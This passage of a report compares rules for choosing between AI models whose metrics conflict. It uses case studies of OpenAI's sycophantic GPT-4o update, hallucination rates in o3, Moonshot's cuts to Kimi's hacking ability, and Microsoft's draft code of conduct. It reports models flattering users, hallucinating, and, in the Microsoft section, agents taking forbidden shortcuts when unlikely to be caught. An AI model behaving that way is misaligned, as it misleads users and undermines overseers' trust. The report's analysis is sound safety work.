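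Any published metric can have this effect, whichever rule a developer uses, so the better remedy is to keep a second test of the same property out of training. Tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI reports that recent models score almost perfectly on its standard test for forbidden content, so the test no longer gives a useful signal. A minimum score on that test would have excluded none of these models, and OpenAI has built a harder test.

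A problem more specific to floors is that they give no credit for exceeding the standard. Under a 30% ceiling on errors, a model with 29% errors beats one with 2% if it is a tenth of a point more accurate. Even a small penalty for errors below the ceiling would fix this.

### Strict priority for one metric

Strict priority means comparing methods on the most important metric and using the next one only to break ties. If accuracy comes first, o4-mini beats gpt-5-thinking-mini, even though it gives only two more right answers per hundred questions and 49 more wrong ones. Putting errors first reverses that result and also ranks gpt-5-thinking-mini above gpt-5-thinking, which gives more than twice as many right answers but makes more errors. It would also rank a model that declined every question above all three, because that model would make no errors.

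The rule gives infinite weight to one metric, so it can sacrifice a large gain on another metric for a trivial gain on that one. If some properties should never be traded away, as the rule's defenders can argue, that usually means a model is unacceptable below a certain level. A floor on the metric captures this without putting every further improvement ahead of all other gains.

Another reply is to count small differences as ties. If an accuracy gap of less than three points counts as a tie, gpt-5-thinking-mini beats o4-mini on errors even when accuracy has priority. This works for two methods, but with three, each method can lose to another. Suppose methods with 80%, 78% and 76% accuracy have error rates of 20%, 15% and 10%. The second beats the first because their accuracy is tied and it makes fewer errors. The third beats the second for the same reason. But the first beats the third,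 because a gap of four points is not a tie.

A priority rule is more reasonable for choosing among versions that are nearly equal on everything else. He et al. used one to pick the default settings for their abstention method. Several versions had broadly similar scores, so they chose the one that was most accurate when it had to answer, because they considered preserving this ability a primary requirement.

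### Combining rankings

Some developers avoid weights by using only each method's rank on each metric. A common version gives a method one point for each rival it beats on each metric and adds up the points. With the two small models and two metrics, each model gets one point. A third metric would break the tie, but the winner depends on which metric is added. gpt-5-thinking-mini would win on the share of attempted questions answered correctly (46% to 24%), while o4-mini would win on the share of questions attempted (99% to 48%).

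Adding a third model also breaks the tie, even if nobody would want to use that model. If gpt-5-thinking-nano joins, gpt-5-thinking-mini beats o4-mini by three points to two. If the third model is instead a hypothetical one that gets 23% right and 77% wrong, o4-mini wins by three points to two. The hypothetical model is worse than o4-mini on both metrics, but its accuracy falls between those of the other two models, so o4-mini gains a point for beating it on accuracy and gpt-5-thinking-mini does not. A company could exploit this by entering a slightly worse copy of its own model.

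Adding a third method can reverse the ranking of the first two. Suppose a method earns one point for each rival it beats on each metric, and A beats B by three points to two. If we add C, which loses to B on all five metrics but beats A on the two where A is weak, B beats A by seven points to six.

| Metrics | Order from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Three | A, B, C |
| Two | B, C, A |

A has six points and B has seven, so B wins, although no metric has changed the order of A and B.

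Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, connected this problem to Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting from 1950. They treated models as candidates and the tasks in a benchmark as voters, and metrics can take the place of tasks. Suppose that there are at least three models and two metrics, and that a rule has to produce a consistent ranking from every possible combination of orders. No such rule can meet all three of these conditions:

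- If every metric puts X above Y, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of X and Y depends only on how the metrics order those two models.
- No single metric always determines the result.

Adding up points breaks the second condition. Strict priority meets the first two but breaks the third, because the leading metric decides everything except ties. Zhang and Hardt also give an example with nine tasks, in which two of three models tie with 10 points each. When a fourth model joins, one of the two moves ahead by 19 points to 16, though every task still puts the original three in the same order. (The paper gives 17 instead of 16, which does not affect the result.)

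A majority vote on each pair of models satisfies the three conditions but may not produce a consistent ranking. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found a real case in a test of formal logic that recorded accuracy, speed and length of output. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. When they searched combinations of accuracy and efficiency metrics, they found such cycles in 51 of 57 subjects. When they added up ranks instead, the order of two models could depend on which other models were included. On world history, adding Llama 2 moved Claude 3 Opus from two places above GPT-3.5 to one place below it, and similar reversals occurred in 44 subjects.

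The theorem applies to rules that must handle every combination of rankings, but real metrics may never produce the combinations that cause problems. Gordienko and colleagues proved that majority voting works if the models can be ordered so that each metric's scores fall steadily on both sides of a single peak. This condition held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they report. With only two metrics, a majority requires both, so voting is the same as discarding dominated methods and leaves o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini tied.

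Arrow's theorem does not cover rules that use how far one method leads another on each metric, such as a weighted sum with fixed weights. But those rules need scores on comparable scales, a requirement that combining ranks was supposed to avoid. Zhang and Hardt also measured stability in 18 benchmarks and found that the more the tasks disagreed, the more irrelevant changes moved the overall ranking. Combining ranks is therefore least dependable when the metrics conflict.

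### Changing the training instead

A developer may be able to avoid the choice by finding a training method that wins on both metrics. OpenAI's table suggests that this is often possible, since the metrics disagree for only one of its three pairs of old and new models. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking beat its predecessor o3 on both metrics and gpt-5-main beat GPT-4o on both, although the accuracy leads were only one and two points. A small model with 24% right answers and 26% wrong ones would resolve the remaining conflict under every rule except those that count declining to answer as a failure.

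Earlier sections described training changes that reduced or removed a conflict, such as a joint reward for correctness and calibration. The two-stage method of Sivakumaran and colleagues, which trains for reasoning that other models can follow and then for correct answers, also improved both metrics on Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Average accuracy rose from 51.5% to 53.0%, and the rate of acknowledging hints rose from 56.7% to 59.2%. Training for correct answers alone gave higher accuracy (54.6%) but a lower rate of acknowledging hints (55.3%), so a developer still had to choose between the two methods.

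A conflict can also disappear as models grow. He and colleagues measured how far a model's accuracy on the questions it answered fell below the level the user had requested. With 4 billion parameters, their method fell short by 1.3 points on average, compared with 9.0 for the joint reward, but it had a lower overall usefulness score. With 30 billion, their method did better on both measures, and its shortfall was 0.1 points, compared with 2.5 for the joint reward.

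Their method also leaves the decision to the user, who sets the required confidence. On two years of problems from the AIME mathematics competition, raising the required confidence from a low level removed many wrong answers while barely changing the share of right answers. Choosing between two fixed models would not have allowed this.

### Researchers and companies

A paper can report every undominated method instead of naming a winner, with scores at several settings, the margin of error for each gap, and the penalty at which the order changes. Readers can then apply their own weights or floors. Publishing the result for each question also helps, because readers cannot run a paired test from two averages.

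A company usually has to choose a default model, and that choice applies the same trade-off between metrics to all its customers. For harms it cannot quantify, a minimum safety standard is the most defensible rule. OpenAI describes GPT-5's safety training this way, as maximizing helpfulness within the limits of its safety policy. For ordinary mistakes, it makes more sense to estimate the expected harm in the product's main uses, including the harm from unanswered questions. The company does not need an exact figure if the same model does best across the plausible range of estimates. On the SimpleQA scores, gpt-5-thinking-mini is the better of the two small models unless errors are almost harmless or an unanswered question is nearly as bad as a false answer.

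If different uses favor different models, the company can offer more than one, or let customers set the required confidence. It still has to choose a default setting.

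## What AI companies did when their own metrics disagreed

Companies usually choose between versions of a model in private. In a few cases, though, a company has published enough about its conflicting results to show what it measured and what it then released.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that proved sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when this was bad for them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. It also describes what the company knew before the launch.

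| Evidence before launch | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests of mathematics, programming, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on checks by expert testers | Some felt that the model's behavior was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the launch process |

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update solely because of the testers' impressions. It chose to launch because the users in the trial had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The update reached all users on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI could tell something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

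The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.4, while user ratings give the frank answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.8. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the frank answer scores higher, 0.58 to 0.48. If they make up 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.60 to 0.55, even though the main reward still gives the frank answer the higher score.

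The user trial was a poor check on this problem because it relied on similar evidence. OpenAI judged the trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to earn them by flattery would do well in it. Wen and colleagues had already found, in the experiments described earlier, that people can approve of wrong answers. The trial was also short. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

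OpenAI had no sycophancy score to compare, so the conflict was between good scores and a few people's unease, not between two metrics that ranked the old and new versions in opposite orders. One case can't show how much weight such impressions deserve, even if the unease looks right in hindsight. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and its account leaves out how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well.

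OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It promised to consider blocking a launch over hallucination, deception, unreliability or personality problems, even if the evidence is only indirect or qualitative and user trials look good. Someone must now explicitly approve the model's behavior before each launch. OpenAI also added sycophancy tests to the launch process, planned an extra trial phase for some releases in which volunteer users give feedback, and said it would publish known limitations even for small updates.

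The new rule resembles the safety floor in the previous section, but it has no numerical threshold, so OpenAI can act on problems it can't yet measure. The same mistake could happen again, because the people who approve a launch can still decide that a tester's doubts are too slight to matter.

### Hallucinations in o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, in the same month. The *o3 and o4 mini system card* includes results from PersonQA, a set of questions about people that OpenAI uses to provoke hallucinations. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, reproduced the scores for both models and the older o1. The last column is the share left over after the other two columns.

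| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

OpenAI's o3 was more accurate than o1 but had a higher hallucination rate, so the two metrics rank the models differently. On both metrics, o4-mini did worse than either model. According to a passage from the card that Willison quotes, OpenAI had expected this because smaller models know less about the world.

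PersonQA's two scores are more likely shares of all questions than of attempted answers, although the system card describes the test as measuring accuracy on attempted answers. Shares of attempted answers should add up to about 100%, but o1's scores add up to only 63%. The remainder would mostly be questions that the model declined. If so, o3 attempted 29 more questions per hundred than o1, giving 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones.

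The break-even penalty is therefore 12/17, or about 0.7 points per wrong answer. Someone who thinks a false statement about a person does at least as much harm as a true one does good should prefer o1, while someone who can easily check the answers may prefer o3. The choice is much closer than the one between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA, where the newer model scored higher under almost any penalty.

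Although o3 did worse than o1 on one kind of safety metric, it was at least as good at resisting jailbreaks. On jailbreaks written by people, o3 avoided unsafe responses 100% of the time and o1 97%. On StrongReject, an academic set of jailbreaks, both scored 97%.

OpenAI published the PersonQA scores and released both models. The account of the GPT-4o episode, published a few weeks later, helps explain why the hallucination rate did not stop the release. Until then, OpenAI had used its hallucination and deception tests mainly to track progress. The tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, so a model could hallucinate twice as often as its predecessor and still pass all of them. Under the rules OpenAI announced in May 2025, such an increase would count as a possible reason to delay a release.

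The next generation did better, at least on SimpleQA, for which OpenAI has published scores for both generations. As described in the previous section, gpt-5-thinking was about as accurate as o3 but gave somewhat fewer wrong answers, and the smaller models improved far more. o3's extra errors were therefore probably not an unavoidable result of reasoning training, although SimpleQA covers many subjects besides people. Outsiders can't easily run PersonQA on newer models, because OpenAI keeps the test internal.

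### Hacking ability removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, deliberately gave up some measured capability. In October 2026, it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training. At launch, the company planned to publish the weights by November 4, which would let anyone download and modify the model.

Moonshot noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily during post-training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced this to security material in the general data used midway through training and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the public release, Moonshot removed the security-related data from both stages and kept the general programming tasks.

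Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts to hacking skills. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives the scores for two other models.

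| Model | Hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3, so it is more dangerous if misused, though less dangerous than it might have been without the cuts.

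Even the 9.5-point drop is uncertain. Among test sizes below 200, only 21 tasks or a multiple of 21 fits all four scores. If the test had 21 tasks, the models solved 19, 18, 17 and 7 of them, and the model solved only two fewer after the cuts. The paired test from the previous section then gives a *z* of at most 1.4, so the drop could easily be chance. The gap between the released model and K3 would be ten tasks, with a *z* of at least 2.3, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

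Moonshot made the cuts because it did not want open weights to extend what AI can do in hacking. It said K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also argued that defenders benefit from open models, for example when checking old software that rarely gets a security review.

This rule limits how good open models can be at hacking, but the limit rises whenever closed models improve, even if nobody has become better at defending against open models. The comparison also depends on what was already public. NIST, the US standards agency, found that K3 outperformed the open-weight model that had been best at cyberattacks as of June 2026, so Moonshot's earlier release had already raised the level among open models.

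There is a good argument for stricter limits on open models than on closed ones. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in about a day, but Moonshot can't recall a model that people have downloaded, so more of the checking has to happen before an open release.

The cuts do not seem to have reduced the model's ordinary programming ability much. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On Moonshot's own test of long programming tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% and K3 about 56%. These figures do not rule out a small loss, because they compare the released model with other models, not with the version that kept the security data. Even a one-point loss would have mattered commercially, since it would account for the whole gap to Claude Opus 5.5.

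The extra post-training also improved another safety-relevant metric, the share of false claims on deliberately difficult prompts, which fell from 23.4% for K3 to 8.3% for K3.1 Pro. K3.1 Pro is more capable than K3 and makes fewer false claims, but it is also better at hacking. A single safety score would hide that the two safety metrics moved in opposite directions.

### Microsoft's written priorities

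A company can also decide in advance which property matters most. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for the models it builds itself. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that the draft's single overriding objective is for people to keep meaningful control over AI. The draft also bars the models from helping with weapons of mass destruction or offensive cyber operations.

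BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that, under Microsoft's draft code, a model must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways that people can understand, and must treat any violation of the code as a failure. The last requirement addresses the concern that an agent may take dangerous actions to finish a task.

Counting violations as failures can change which model wins. Suppose agent A finishes 90 of 100 tasks but breaks a rule in 15 of those, while agent B finishes 80 and breaks a rule in 2 of those. A finishes more tasks, but B wins 78 to 75 if violations count as failures. The benchmark in Plaut's study of agents instead scored helpfulness and safety separately.

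A training reward built on this principle would need more than a zero for violations. Suppose an agent can't finish a task within the rules. It can admit this and score 0, or take a forbidden shortcut that scores 1 if nobody notices and loses *L* points if somebody does. If the chance of detection is *d*, the expected score of the shortcut is

$$(1-d) - dL$$

The shortcut lowers the expected score only if *L* is greater than (1 − *d*)/*d*. With an 80% chance of detection, a penalty above 0.25 is enough, but with a 10% chance it must be above 9. If a violation scores the same as an honest failure, *L* is zero, and the shortcut raises the expected score whenever it has any chance of going undetected. A reward that scores answers only as right or wrong encourages a model to guess for the same reason.

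Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that the draft also forbids models from hiding their reasoning. That rule will be hard to enforce by testing because different measures of faithfulness often disagree.

When Microsoft published the draft, it had not used it to train any model. The company asked for public comments over six weeks and planned to issue a revised version in late 2026 to guide its models from 2027. The draft is therefore evidence of what Microsoft intends, but not of how much capability it would give up. Clearer evidence would be Microsoft holding back a model because it broke the code, or releasing a lower-scoring version because a more capable one broke it.

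### Rules for when a model gets worse

Companies' frameworks for severe risks mostly set out what a company will do when a model becomes capable enough to cause serious harm, rather than when its metrics disagree. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), for example, has thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations, advanced autonomy, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Such a framework should detect a change like the increase in Kimi's hacking ability. A model that became less well calibrated, or that hallucinated twice as often, would not obviously cross any of these thresholds.

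OpenAI's May 2025 promise covers such cases, since it includes hallucination, deception and reliability. But it sets no limit and does not specify whether a model must meet a fixed standard or only be no worse than the previous one.

The choice between a fixed limit and one relative to an earlier model would have mattered for o3. A fixed ceiling of 35% on the PersonQA hallucination rate would have allowed o3, at 33%, and stopped o4-mini, at 48%. A rule that no model may be more than five percentage points worse than o1 would have stopped both.

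Small losses can add up under a limit relative to the previous release. If each release may be up to four points worse than the one before, five releases could raise the hallucination rate from 16% to 36% without breaking the rule. Comparing every new model with the best earlier one would prevent this. A fixed ceiling would also prevent it, but would allow the rate to jump sharply if the previous release was well below the ceiling. A company could use both kinds of limit and publish its reason for any exception.

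### What companies leave out

These cases became public for different reasons, and none of them is a typical launch. OpenAI had not planned to announce the GPT-4o update because it expected the changes to be subtle. It explained the problem only after releasing the model in a product that, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had 500 million weekly users. Willison called the company's first explanation "relatively thin", and a detailed one followed a few days later. If a similar problem had been harder for users to notice, the public might never have heard about it.

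Good decisions are even less visible. Suppose a company tests 20 candidate models, rejects five because they are less honest, and releases one with a flaw that everybody notices. Outsiders see one bad decision and none of the five good ones. A company that never tested for honesty would look much the same to them. Published cases therefore can't show how often companies put safety first, but they can reveal weaknesses in a launch process, such as a missing test or the use of the same reward to both train and check a model.

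Companies' explanations of their own mistakes also call for some caution. OpenAI called its account of the GPT-4o training an early assessment, and the account did not include an experiment that removed the user-rating reward and measured sycophancy again. The reward is a plausible cause, especially since user ratings can favor agreeable answers, as OpenAI knew, but the account does not separate the reward's effect from the effects of the other changes.

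Publishing an unflattering number can also bring bad press. After the o3 release, Willison counted dozens of headlines about the rise in hallucinations and doubted that the result deserved so many. A company that expects this reaction has a reason to leave the metric out next time.

Moonshot's comparison is unusual because it includes a score for a version the company chose not to release. Maier suggests that other developers could publish the same kind of comparison. They would not have to release the rejected model or describe its training in detail. Readers would need only a capability score and a safety score for both versions, from the same tests, to work out what the company had gained and given up.
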